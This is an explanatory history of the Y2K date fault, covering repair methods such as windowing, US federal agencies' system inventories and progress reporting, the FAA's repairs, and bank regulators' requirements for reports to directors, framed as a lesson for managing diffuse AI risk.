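# Y2K and the boardroom: how companies and governments handled a hidden computer risk, and what it teaches about AI

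## The date fault and why it was hard to find

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in computers that stored years as two digits and so could misread 2000 as 1900. It was in millions of programs and in the chips inside lifts, pumps and medical devices. During the late 1990s companies and governments searched for it, repaired what they found and tested the repairs. According to a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books, the American research firm Gartner Group put the worldwide cost at $600 billion, while the bank Morgan Stanley estimated about a seventh of that. On 1 January 2000 many small things broke, but no society came to a halt. People have argued ever since about whether the work prevented a disaster or there was never one to prevent. The argument has some bearing on artificial intelligence, whose risks are also spread across many systems and owners.

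### Two digits

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had good reason to write 69 for 1969. Core memory on the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, cost about $1 a byte (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, 1999). Each digit took a byte, so leaving "19" off a thousand dates in memory saved about $2,000. Data arrived on punched cards with eighty columns, one character to a column, and programmers didn't want to use two of them for a century that was always the same. One economist has argued that the choice would have been rational even if everyone had foreseen the repair bill, because the early savings compounded for decades.

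Almost nobody foresaw that programs written with two-digit years would still be in use in 2000. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself, had been proud of saving the space, and had never imagined them lasting more than a few years (quoted in Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). Martyn Thomas led Deloitte & Touche Consulting's international Y2K services, so he knows the work firsthand and has some stake in its reputation. Memory became cheap, but new software still had to exchange data with old software, and two-digit years still appeared in new programs well into the 1990s.

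Suppose a pension system stores a member's birth year as 45 and subtracts it from the current two-digit year to find her age. In 1999 it computes 99 − 45 = 54, which is right. A year later it computes 00 − 45 = −45, when she is 55. If the program has no room for a minus sign, it records 45, which is worse because 45 is a plausible age.

Programs that compared two-digit years began to fail long before the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. For example, a bank's program in 1997 might check whether a loan has matured by testing whether its end year is smaller than the current year. A loan due in 2002 is stored as 02, which is smaller than 97, so the program would treat the loan as 95 years overdue when it still has five years to run. Thomas repeats a story that Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its system read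 an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1996 the Visa network told its member banks not to issue cards that expired after December 1999.

Sorting by two-digit year also fails, because 00 comes before 99 and records from January 2000 land ahead of everything from the 1990s. A program that takes the last record as the latest will keep using the one from December 1999.

Some of these errors stop a program or print obvious nonsense. Others produce bad data that nobody notices until much later, and the Senate committee warned that users would then have to correct the accumulated errors while still looking for the cause.

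Programs had other date faults too. Some programmers had used 99 as a code for "last record in the file". Others knew that century years are not normally leap years but missed the exception for those divisible by 400, so they got 2000 wrong. Thomas notes that programmers who knew only the every-four-years rule got it right. One version of the start-up software in personal computers, sold in 1994 and 1995, reset any date after 1999 to 1994, and no program running on the machine could override it.

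### The repairs

The thorough repair is to widen every year to four digits. But the width of each field is part of a database's structure, so widening one means changing every program that reads the file, then the programs that exchange data with those. Somebody must also convert the archives and test everything. The GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that testing might take more than a year and use over half the budget.

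Replacing a system avoided working through old code, and it made sense where a company was going to buy a new one anyway. But new software often arrives late, and the GAO warned that some replacement systems might not be ready even for testing until late 1999. Retiring a system, meaning switching it off, was the cheapest option if someone could establish that nothing still depended on it.

Clock rollback, which the Senate committee lists as "year shifting", is more ingenious. It sets a machine's clock back 28 years, so that 2000 becomes 1972. The calendar repeats every 28 years, because there are seven weekdays and a four-year leap cycle. The weekdays and the leap day therefore still fall correctly. But the software must subtract 28 from the year of every date coming in and add 28 to the year of every date going out. If the programmers miss a place where this is needed, the software can print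 documents dated in the 1970s. Dates before 1928 also shift into the previous century. For example, 1927 becomes 1899, which the machine stores as 99. In 2028 the shifted clock reaches 00 and the original fault returns.

### Windowing, and what happened in 2020

Most repairers seem to have chosen something quicker. Windowing keeps the two digits and adds a rule for guessing the century. The programmer picks a pivot year; the program reads years at or above the pivot as 19xx and years below it as 20xx. With a pivot of 30 the results look like this:

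| True year | Stored as | Read as |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 45 | 1945 |
| 1999 | 99 | 1999 |
| 2000 | 00 | 2000 |
| 2002 | 02 | 2002 |
| 2029 | 29 | 2029 |
| 2030 | 30 | 1930 |
| 1928 | 28 | 2028 |

All three earlier examples now give correct results. The pensioner's age is 2000 − 1945 = 55, the loan due in 2002 has five years left in 1997, and 2000 sorts after 1999. The file formats do not have to change.

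The last two rows show the drawbacks. A two-digit year can distinguish only a hundred years, here 1930 to 2029, so the program reads a birth year of 1928 as 2028. In 2030 it will read the current year as 1930, and every calculation that depends on the current year will break as it would have in 2000. Long contracts can fail sooner. A 30-year mortgage granted in 2000 ends in 2030, which the system reads as 1930, so the mortgage looks expired as soon as the customer signs. A sliding pivot, which the program recalculates each year, removes the 2030 deadline but keeps the hundred-year limit. Different systems could also use different pivots, so "35" could mean 1935 in one and 2035 in another.

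Programmers knew all this and expected somebody to replace the old systems in time. In Computer Weekly's *Has Y2K windowing been addressed by banks or is Y2.02K a risk?*, a programmer who had worked on Y2K projects at British banks said that many used a pivot of 20 and that much of the code was still running. On such a system, the calculated age of a customer born in 1984 goes from 35 in 2019 to minus 64 in 2020. O'Gara (2020) quotes an estimate from New Scientist that 80 per cent of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing, and reports the scholar Dylan Mulvin's view that it was the worst available solution because it only deferred the problem. That seems harsh, because the deadline could not move, there were too few programmers, and an unfinished repair would have been worse.

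Fewer failures were documented in 2020 than the headlines suggested. Aite-Novarica's *Considering the Y2K Problem—Again* describes the clearest case, a large unnamed insurer whose first bills of 2020 were dated a century early because its date window had run out. Splunk, whose software indexes other computers' logs, warned customers in *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* that unpatched copies would misdate incoming data. Its pattern for two-digit years accepted only the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The company and its code both date from after 2000, so the fault came from using the old shortcut in new software, not from a Y2K repair. The corrected pattern adds only the 2020s, which postpones the same fault until 2030.

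New York's parking meters are the case people remember, but an expired pivot probably didn't cause their failure. About 14,000 of them stopped taking cards. The city said the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020, as CBS New York's *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* reported. The manufacturer blamed an anti-fraud setting, in a statement that the city published in NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020). Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, doubted the Y2K explanation because the failures reportedly began on 2 January. The city's release dates them to 1 January, so that argument fails, but nothing in the release points to an expired pivot either. Thousands of Polish cash registers also stopped printing receipts that week, and *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes a report that blames a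 clock glitch without saying what kind.

### Why nobody could see the whole of it

These faults were easy to understand once found, but finding them was the expensive part. The Senate committee cited estimates of 36 million programs in more than 500 programming languages, and no search tool could cover them all. Many of the US government's systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented. The GAO expected agencies to find that some systems were missing their source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to change a program.

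The date fault could also be in embedded systems, the chips or small computers built into equipment. A lift, for example, may keep a calendar to track when its next service is due. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. In the power industry, the Senate committee explained, a single circuit board could carry 20 to 50 chips from various makers, and two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different chips. Engineers therefore learned little about one unit by testing another. A backup of the same design gave no protection because it would fail at the same moment. Failures could also appear in unexpected places. In a 1997 test, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system locked the doors so that nobody could get in or out.

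Companies had also bought much of their software from suppliers who kept the source code secret, so they had to rely on what the suppliers told them. A product that passed tests at the factory could still fail when used with the customer's other systems. Thomas also describes suppliers who, to sell upgrades, refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock.

A company that repaired all its own systems could still receive bad data from other organisations. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under United Nations auspices, warned in 1999 that wrong data fed into a newly repaired system could corrupt a company's central database. The GAO advised agencies to build filters for incoming files. A filter will stop a record dated 1900, but it is much less likely to catch a pensioner's age that another organisation's unrepaired program has computed as 45, because 45 is a plausible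 age.

Y2K was a diffuse technology risk, meaning that it was spread in small pieces across many systems and owners, so nobody saw its full extent. Programmers did not know which parts of the business would stop without their code, and the managers who understood the business had often never heard of that code.

### How a fault in code reached the boardroom

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to appoint and supervise the chief executive, approve large commitments of money, and satisfy itself that managers are dealing with whatever could seriously damage the business. A board would not normally deal with the details of a date field. In the FDIC's *Safety and Soundness Guidelines Concerning the Year 2000 Business Risk* (1997), a letter from the federal deposit insurer to directors and chief executives, US bank regulators said that the board should oversee the Y2K effort and senior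 management should run it from day to day.

Several things pushed the problem up to senior management. AT&T's estimate of its repair costs rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Only someone above the individual departments could decide whose systems came first and which other projects should wait. Much of the risk also lay outside the computer department, with suppliers and, for a bank, with borrowers whose businesses might fail. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients that they would need assurance about critical systems before approving accounts that assumed the company would stay in business.

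Senior managers were slow to recognise the problem. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of it, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. Nearly four years later, the Senate committee still complained that boardrooms widely regarded Y2K as a technical matter that did not need executives' attention.

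### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, publishes an early warning |
| 1984 | Jerome and Marilyn Murray publish the book *Computers in Crisis* |
| 1993 | Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" appears in the trade paper *Computerworld* |
| 1996 | Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urges President Clinton to create a Y2K commission; British government and industry launch Taskforce 2000 |
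| 1997 | US bank regulators and the GAO issue guidance on managing repairs |
| February 1998 | Clinton creates the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which John Koskinen goes on to chair |
| April 1998 | The US Senate votes unanimously to set up its special committee |
| October 1998 | A US law gives basic legal protection to Y2K statements that companies make in good faith |
| February 1999 | The International Y2K Cooperation Center opens with World Bank funding |
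| 1 January 2000 | The rollover |
| 29 February 2000 | The leap day, the next date that could trip faulty software; the Senate committee's mandate ends |
| March 2000 | The official effort winds down |

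## How US federal agencies listed and ranked their systems

When the Y2K work began, no US federal agency had a complete list of its own computer systems, according to John Koskinen, who ran the government's effort from early 1998. GAO recorded his judgement in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), its review of what the government had learned. By 1999 the 24 largest departments and agencies had listed about 6,200 systems they considered vital, and they reported on them to the White House every quarter. Auditors, congressional staff and the White House all published figures during the work, so it is possible to trace how the list was made and how reliable it was.

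### The five phases

GAO's 1997 guide divided Y2K work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget, based its reporting on the same phases, so very different agencies reported their progress in the same terms.

The awareness phase relied mostly on senior management's authority. Senior managers had to issue a policy directive, appoint a programme manager, approve a strategy and set up a council of executives to settle disputes over priorities. GAO warned that without this backing, the computer managers might not get the staff and money they needed.

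During assessment, each agency made an inventory of every system that the date fault might affect. The inventory also had to cover equipment that computer departments did not usually look after, such as telephone exchanges and building controls. Each entry recorded which part of the agency's work the system supported, its owner, its hardware and programming languages, its connections to other systems, and whether its source code and documentation still existed. The agency then marked the systems it could not repair and estimated the cost of repairing the rest. It ranked the systems by how much harm a failure would do and when each would first fail.

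In the renovation phase, agencies converted, replaced or retired each system, recorded every change and informed everyone who exchanged data with the system. In the validation phase, they tested single modules, then linked modules, then the whole system, and finally the whole system with real operational data. GAO advised testing on separate machines so that tests could not corrupt working databases. In the implementation phase, agencies put the repaired system back into daily use, sometimes with the old one running alongside. GAO estimated that formal testing catches only 80 to 90 per cent of software errors, so agencies needed some months of normal operation before the deadline to find the rest.

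GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998. At the end of August 1997, only twelve of the 24 agencies had completed their assessments, and the other twelve accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected cost. GAO told Congress in March 1998 that the Air Force had spent more than 45 per cent of its available time on awareness and assessment. Gartner recommended spending no more than about a quarter of the time on them.

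### Deciding what was critical

GAO defined a mission-critical system as one that supports a core activity of the organisation. It said agencies must repair or replace these systems, should do the same for systems that support other important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. It advised agencies to identify their core activities first, judge how a failure would affect each one, and only then match systems to them.

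OMB let agencies decide which of their systems were mission-critical, reasoning that they knew the systems and would have to answer for their programmes. Their choices varied widely. The Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that six parts of the department had classed all their systems as mission-critical, while three reported that fewer than 10 per cent of theirs needed fixing by 2000. Kathleen Adams, who chaired the government's interagency Y2K committee, told Government Executive (1998) that every agency defined the term a little differently.

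The Defense Department later found a better method, which it called thin-line analysis. Staff traced the path that information followed during a military mission, classed every system on that path as critical, and then tested them all together.

### How the count changed

The table gives the mission-critical totals that agencies reported to OMB. The last column is approximate except for November 1997 and December 1999, when OMB published the number.

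| Date | Systems on the list | Share ready | Systems ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21% | 1,610 |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% | 1,630 |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | 2,296 |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% | 2,750 |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% | 2,930 |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | 50% | 3,670 |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% | 5,780 |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | 6,167 |

Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997) reported the opening figures, along with a cost estimate of $2.8 billion. Three months later, the share of systems that were ready had fallen because agencies had added some 900 systems to the list while the number ready barely changed. That autumn, the Energy Department found another 69 critical systems, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, found 245 that it had not yet assessed.

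Between August 1997 and February 1998, the Defense Department's count of critical systems fell from 3,695 to 2,915 because it reclassified 780 as non-critical, not because it repaired them. Civilian agencies reclassified another 470. A staff member for Stephen Horn, the California congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the federal effort, called this "a bit suspicious".

The suspicion was reasonable, because removing an unrepaired system from the list raises the share of systems that are ready even if no one repairs anything. According to OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998), agencies removed a net 514 systems between February and May 1998, and the share ready rose from 35 to 40 per cent. If none of those 514 was ready, the share on an unchanged list would have been about 37 per cent. Roughly half of that quarter's increase may therefore have come from shortening the list.

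But there was also a good case for cutting the list of critical systems. GAO told Congress in March 1998 that agencies were unlikely to finish everything and had to identify the systems that mattered most. They could not do that by calling every system critical. Bruce Webster, who chaired a Washington group of Y2K specialists, said in Nextgov's *Feds not IDing key systems for Y2K fixes, GAO says* (1998) that agencies could not write contingency plans for carrying on if a system failed until they had settled their priorities.

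Agencies do not seem to have abandoned work on the systems they reclassified as non-critical. OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) put non-critical systems at over 97 per cent complete. Reclassification therefore made progress look better in the 1998 reports but probably made little difference to what agencies eventually repaired. It also changed how OMB later described the starting point. OMB's last report of 1999 gave it as 21 per cent of "more than 6,000" systems, although the May 1997 list had 7,649.

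A more serious problem was that agencies' reports of readiness were not always reliable. In March 1998 GAO complained that OMB relied mainly on agencies' own reports, without consistent checks. OMB had not specified what an agency must do to complete a phase, and it did not ask about replacement systems unless they were at least two months late. Independent checks became routine after that. At the end of 1998 the health department reported as ready 54 systems run by outside contractors for the agency in charge of Medicare. Medicare is the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. An independent reviewer found serious problems, and GAO testified that none of the 54 was ready. They made up less than 1 per cent of the federal list, but Medicare could not process its claims without them.

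OMB originally gave agencies until November 1999 to put repaired systems into use, but late in 1997 it moved the deadline to March 1999 to leave time for errors to show up in ordinary running. 92 per cent of critical systems met the March deadline, and 11 of the 24 agencies had at least one that did not. By June, 410 systems at ten agencies were still unfinished, according to *Y2K grades rise, but some systems not ready* (Dorobek and Tiboni, 1999). In September 217 remained, 169 of them at the Defense Department, according to Computerworld. Eight remained in mid-December, and OMB described them as mainly administrative.

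Like AT&T's, the federal cost estimate tripled, rising from $2.8 billion in May 1997 to $5.0 billion a year later and $8.38 billion by December 1999. OMB had warned early on that some agencies' estimates were too low. The final figure covers repairs to critical and non-critical systems, testing, contingency planning and air conditioning. It leaves out replacements that agencies would have bought anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems, so it understates the cost of the government's dependence on computers. It is also only part of what the country spent.

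### Pressure on agency heads

Horn's subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996. In February 1997 GAO added the problem to its high-risk list to get agencies to pay more attention. It had kept the list since 1990 for government operations especially exposed to waste, fraud or mismanagement. OMB required quarterly progress reports from May 1997. Starting with its second report, OMB sorted the agencies into three tiers, with four at the bottom, twelve in the middle and eight making sufficient progress. Agencies had to report any critical system that fell more than two months behind, and they had to have a contingency plan for any system that was late in two consecutive reports.

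OMB also made 1999 funding for other computer projects depend on Y2K progress. The Agriculture Department barred computer purchases over $25,000 unless its chief information officer approved them as emergencies or Y2K work.

Horn used embarrassment to press agencies. His subcommittee gave each one a letter grade, and the press printed the results. In March 1998 the government as a whole got a D-minus, and Defense, Transportation, State, Labor and Education all failed. Each grade appeared beside the share of systems that the agency was on course to finish by the deadline, which was 36 per cent at Defense, 33 per cent at Transportation and 63 per cent across the government. The grades also depended on other factors, since the emergency management agency got a D-minus with 77 per cent and the nuclear regulator got a C-minus with 71.

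These projections turned out to be far too pessimistic: a year later the overall figure was 92 per cent. The grades may be part of the reason. The Energy Department told GAO that the report cards had caught senior managers' attention and motivated them. A forecast that frightens people into working faster will look wrong afterwards, and it is hard to tell it from one that was simply bad. The government's final grade, in November 1999, was a B-plus.

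John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, had been OMB's deputy director for management. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, he recalled asking each agency for a representative who could make decisions on the spot and persuading independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve to join. He told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the problem, only to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting, because managers who expected the question would want some progress to report. Koskinen was describing his own work many years later, but OMB's reports from the time support part of his account. In June 1998, OMB announced that he would attend the monthly Y2K briefings at the departments in the bottom tier.

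Two later changes made the list more useful. Several agencies had planned to write contingency plans only for systems whose repairs were already late, and GAO objected that this left them unprepared for a system that passed its tests and then failed. OMB responded in March 1998 by asking for plans covering every core function. A year later it named 42 high-impact programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare, and made one agency responsible for each. A benefit payment can pass through a federal agency, a state office, the Treasury and a bank, so a list of one agency's systems will not show whether the money arrives. By December 1999 there were 43 such programmes, and agencies had tested 30 of them from end to end. States ran ten of the other 13.

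### The Federal Aviation Administration

Each of the FAA's 20 centres for high-altitude traffic depended on about 50 interrelated computer systems, most of them unique to the agency. The FAA started early enough, setting up a Y2K team and a steering committee and issuing guidance on repairs between May and September 1996. But it did not appoint a programme manager for Y2K until July 1997, and that manager had no approved strategy to enforce. According to GAO's *FAA Computer Systems* (1998), each of the agency's 13 divisions could therefore decide for itself if, when and how to repair its systems. The FAA's chief information officer worked inside one of those divisions and had no authority over the people who developed air traffic control systems.

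By November 1997 the FAA had assessed 38 per cent of its systems. Its cost estimate of $246 million came from managers who did not yet know what needed repair. In January 1998 GAO concluded that the FAA would not finish in time at its current pace. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers told the FAA that their own repairs would be irrelevant if the agency was not ready.

The FAA then set up a strong central programme office and completed its inventory, and by OMB's deadline of September 1998 it had finished 99 per cent of its repairs. It caught up so fast partly because there was less to repair than the inventory had suggested. GAO testified in March 1999 that the FAA had judged 224 of its 423 mission-critical systems to need no change. The FAA also ranked its air traffic systems by their importance to the national network and the difficulty of repairing them, and identified 26 as posing the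 greatest risk.

Installation took longer. Route Fifty's *Readying for 2000* (1998) reported in December that 59 critical systems would miss the March deadline. The FAA had to deploy about 75 air traffic systems across some 654 facilities, which the programme manager estimated would require about 4,500 separate activations by the end of June 1999, with no room for delay. In early March, 14 of the 26 riskiest systems were not yet in service.

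GAO also reviewed the test records for six systems that the FAA had declared validated, and accepted three. For a radar system that ran on a 1960s computer, programmers had searched the code for ten pieces of text such as DATE and YEAR. That search would have missed abbreviated names such as CURDAT, for "current date", which programs in that machine's language often use. The tests had checked file transfers but not aircraft tracking. For the other two systems, GAO could not tell whether the FAA had run the required tests for all eleven critical dates, and the test plan for one was dated after the tests. FAA officials replied that they believed the radar code contained no date-related items and that they would test the tracking functions later.

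The FAA ran a more convincing test on 10 and 11 April 1999 at Denver airport and four other Colorado sites. It split its systems there in two. One half handled real traffic while the other ran with its clocks set forward to 31 December 1999 and rolled over into the new year. GCN (1999) reported that the two halves performed almost identically.

At the real rollover the FAA had a few faults, fixed them quickly, and told GAO that none had affected safety, service or capacity. A graphic weather display began to date its data 2010, and a system of that name had been among the 26 that the FAA ranked as riskiest. A system that warns of sudden wind changes near the ground also failed at eight sites, which could have been serious in bad weather. One version of it was among the three systems whose test records GAO had accepted. GAO did not identify in its account which version failed, so this may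 be a coincidence, but good test records did not guarantee that a system would work.

### What lasted after the deadline

In September 2000, GAO listed the practices it thought worth keeping. For individual agencies, these were senior managers' attention, risk analysis, project management, inventories, independent review, testing and contingency plans. For the government as a whole, they were congressional oversight, central leadership, cooperation with states and companies, open communication, and flexibility over staff and money.

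Agencies reported keeping much of their Y2K work. The Environmental Protection Agency had its first list of hardware, software and licences by office. The housing department had a map of how its systems connected with each other and with outside partners, and had already used it in several later projects. The State Department kept its new procedures for controlling software changes. The Defense Department announced that it would track its financial systems in a "Y2K like" way.

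The evidence for this is thin, though. Only nine of the 24 agencies gave GAO a formal account of their lessons, and GAO did not check whether the accounts were valid. Many of the accounts described what agencies intended to do. GAO's report also cites recent audits that found significant computer security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies, including poor control over software changes and weak or missing plans for keeping services going. Agencies said Y2K had taught them lessons in both areas. Probably the inventories and test scripts lasted because agencies could file and reuse them, whereas software controls and continuity plans need regular checking, and the people who had done it moved on when the deadline passed.

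Central leadership lapsed, as GAO acknowledged. The President's Council existed only to deal with Y2K. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO asked Congress to consider creating a federal chief information officer to give other computing problems, especially security, the same full-time attention. OMB objected that its deputy director already had the authority, and that Y2K had been much simpler than security because it was finite and had a fixed deadline. GAO answered that the deputy director had too many other duties. The E-Government Act, which became law in December 2002, created an office with a presidentially appointed head but placed it inside OMB. GAO considered this substantially what it had asked for. The office opened in April 2003, more than three years after the rollover.

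OMB had the stronger argument when it said Y2K was simpler than computer security. Nearly all the pressure on agency heads in 1998 and 1999 depended on Y2K's fixed date. The percentage of systems ready is meaningful only if work on a system can be finished, and a bad grade hurts more when everyone knows the day the failure would show. In computer security, attackers keep changing their methods, so no agency can report that it is 99.9 per cent done.

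Tom Giammo, a former GAO official, told Nextgov in *Lessons learned* that emotion had driven the agencies, and that proper risk management would have saved considerable time and money. Federal figures partly support him. Agencies ranked their systems but finished over 97 per cent of the non-critical ones as well, so the ranking mostly decided the order of the work and seldom led anyone to leave a system alone and see whether it broke. That was wasteful if an agency could have repaired a minor system cheaply in January 2000. In 1998, OMB thought agencies could not count on doing so, because the problem was so widespread that immediate help would probably not be available.

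## What bank regulators required directors to be told

Horn's report cards pressured agency heads by embarrassing them in public. US bank regulators had stronger powers. They already sent examiners into every bank and could issue orders enforceable in federal court. From late 1997 they used these powers to decide how much boards of directors would be told about Y2K, and how often. Most companies left that decision to their managers.

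### From chief executives to directors

Five agencies supervised American banks and similar lenders. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) were responsible for state-chartered banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was responsible for savings institutions, known as thrifts, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) for credit unions. The agencies coordinated through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which first warned the industry about Y2K in June 1996.

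In May 1997 the FFIEC followed up with *Year 2000 Project Management Awareness* (1997), which used the same five phases as GAO's guide. Banks had until the end of September 1997 to identify their mission-critical systems and until the end of 1998 to finish most of the programming. The regulators addressed the statement to chief executives. Staff were to alert executive management if a critical system looked unlikely to be ready.

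Within months the regulators concluded that many banks still saw Y2K as a problem for the computer department and had not given it enough money. Their next statement, which the FDIC circulated on 17 December 1997, went to boards of directors as well. Eugene Ludwig, the FFIEC's chairman, warned in a press release that institutions treating Y2K "only as a technology issue" would be "caught short". The release is attached to NCUA's *Year 2000 Business Risk* (1998), a letter to credit unions.

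### The quarterly report

Directors had to demand a status report from management at least once a quarter. The regulators expected more detail from banks with complicated operations, but every report had to cover:

- the overall progress of the project, including anything started since the last report;
- progress against the project plan and its benchmarks;
- the state of the work at key suppliers, business partners, trading counterparties and large borrowers, with any weaknesses found and the dates by which the bank would have to make critical decisions;
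- the results of internal and external tests;
- contingency plans, in case the bank's own systems or its suppliers' were not ready.

Some banks repaired their own critical software. Their directors also had to receive:

- the total number of applications (separate programs or groups of programs) in the inventory, and the number of critical ones in each of the five phases;
- progress in renovating, testing and installing the critical applications;
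- the number of critical applications by chosen treatment, meaning repair, a supplier's upgrade, retirement, outsourcing or testing only;
- a summary of test results.

These counts resemble the ones that federal agencies sent to OMB, but it was harder to make them look better by reclassifying systems. A bank director who saw the full inventory and the critical count together each quarter could notice if the critical count shrank.

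Managers had to tell the board immediately if the project missed a critical benchmark, rather than wait for the next report. The minutes had to record any important action the board took. Examiners could read the board's reports, at the bank or from their own offices, and compare them with their own findings. These records would also show later whether directors had known about a problem, which could matter if shareholders sued them.

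In March 1998 the FFIEC's *Guidance Concerning the Year 2000 Impact on Customers* also required managers to rate the Y2K risk that important customers posed as high, medium or low. Each quarter they had to tell the board which of those customers were not dealing with the problem and how the bank was responding. The bank could shorten a risky borrower's loan, ask for more collateral, or add a contract clause letting it demand early repayment if the borrower neglected its repairs. Banks had until 30 September 1998 to assess most of these customers.

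### An invented board report

No particular format was compulsory. The table is an invented report from an imaginary small bank, covering everything on both lists.

| Subject | Report to directors, quarter ending 30 September 1998 |
|---|---|
| Overall progress | Six of 18 critical applications are repaired, tested and back in daily use. Joint tests with the cash-machine network began in August. |
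| Against the plan | The plan called for eight by now. The loan and safe-deposit systems failed their tests. The supplier of the deposit system missed its delivery date of 31 August, and managers told the board on 1 September. |
| Inventory | 64 applications, 18 of them critical. No change since June. |
| Critical applications by phase | Assessment 0, renovation 5, validation 7, implementation 6. |
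| Critical applications by treatment | Repair 5, supplier's upgrade 8, outsource 1, retire 1, test only 3. |
| Test results | Ten tested, eight passed. The loan system charged negative interest across 31 December 1999. Safe-deposit billing rejected 29 February 2000. Programmers are repairing both. |
| Suppliers and partners | Seven of nine key suppliers have delivered, and one is on schedule for November. The deposit-system supplier now promises 16 November, eleven weeks late. The cash-machine network and the bank's trading counterparties report no delays. |
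| Large borrowers | 40 assessed: 31 low risk, 6 medium, 3 high. A food distributor that owes $2.1 million has no repair plan. Managers will not renew its loan in December without one. |
| Contingency plans | Written for the 12 critical applications not yet in daily use. Trigger date for the deposit system: 30 November 1998. |
| Decision for the board | Whether to pay $15,000 to reserve a place with another deposit-system supplier. |

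A director with no programming experience can see from this page that the deposit system is the main danger and that the board has two months to deal with it. She could not have learned that from the figure of six out of 18. The weakness of such a report is that managers are reporting on their own work. In late 1998 the regulators required someone independent, such as an auditor or an employee from outside the project, to help check the tests.

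### Trigger dates

A trigger date is the day on which the bank stops waiting for a repair and starts its alternative. The bank finds it by counting back from the deadline. In the invented example, suppose that moving to another supplier takes five months, and staff training and final testing take one month each. The regulators wanted all testing of critical systems finished by 30 June 1999, so the trigger date is seven months earlier, 30 November 1998. If the bank waits until February, it can no longer finish the switch by the deadline, even though the plan still describes it.

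The regulators told banks to allow for conversion and training and to find out whether an alternative existed. If a complicated repair was in doubt, a bank might have to start on the alternative while still working on the repair, and pay for both. It might also have to pay a fee to hold a place with a second supplier. The FFIEC's *Guidance Concerning Contingency Planning in Connection with Year 2000 Readiness*, issued in May 1998, left the decision on paying this fee to directors and senior managers, who were to weigh the chance that the current supplier would fail, its record of meeting deadlines, and the time a move would take.

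Regulators did not insist on a contingency plan for late repairs to systems due by 31 July 1998, because these were so close to completion. The bank still had to set a date on which it would write the plan if the system had not arrived.

The regulators also wanted banks to plan for systems that passed their tests and failed anyway, as GAO had urged federal agencies to do. The plan started from the bank's activities, such as taking deposits. For each activity, the bank had to decide the minimum service it would accept if one of the systems behind it failed. If the cash machines went down, for example, it would need more tellers. In questions and answers that accompany OCC's *Year 2000 Q&A Guidance* (1998), the FFIEC set 30 June 1999 as the latest date for substantially completing these plans and asked boards to review and approve them.

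### Tests instead of certificates

In May 1997 the FFIEC told banks to make sure that their suppliers were willing to certify their products as ready for 2000, and to require a certificate in contracts for new products. It withdrew the suggestion in December because only a bank's own test, not a supplier's certificate, could show that a product would work when connected to that bank's other systems.

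Two suppliers' programs could each work correctly and be honestly certified, yet still misread each other's dates if they used different pivot years. The regulators told banks to ask every supplier how it had repaired its product and, if it had used windowing, which pivot year it had chosen.

Some banks hoped that a certificate from a nationally recognised organisation would replace testing. In August, the FFIEC (1998) said that certification was "not a substitute for testing", because such organisations generally reviewed a supplier's procedures without running the software. Banks also had to test programs with four-digit years, because a screen might ask for all eight digits of a date while the software behind it dropped the century and calculated with six.

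This was a heavy demand on small banks, many of which ran bought software or sent their data to an outside company for processing. The regulators first allowed customers of processing companies to rely on proxy tests, in which the company tested with a sample of similar banks and shared the results. In August 1998 they extended this to banks that bought software packages, and let the packages' user groups run the tests. The tested software had to be the version the bank would use, and the bank had to show that any difference in equipment would not matter. The users, not the supplier, had to decide what to test.

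A bank still had to test anything it used that the group had not tested, such as interest on home equity credit lines. Proxy testing therefore saved work without making banks rely on the supplier's word again.

### The Georgia orders

The regulators began enforcing their demands a month before the December statement. In November 1997 the Federal Reserve (1997) announced its first Y2K enforcement action, a cease-and-desist order against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation of Eatonton, Georgia. The FDIC and the state banking commissioner issued orders against the company's three banks. The group had $209 million in assets, according to American Banker's *Government gets tough with bank on year 2000*.

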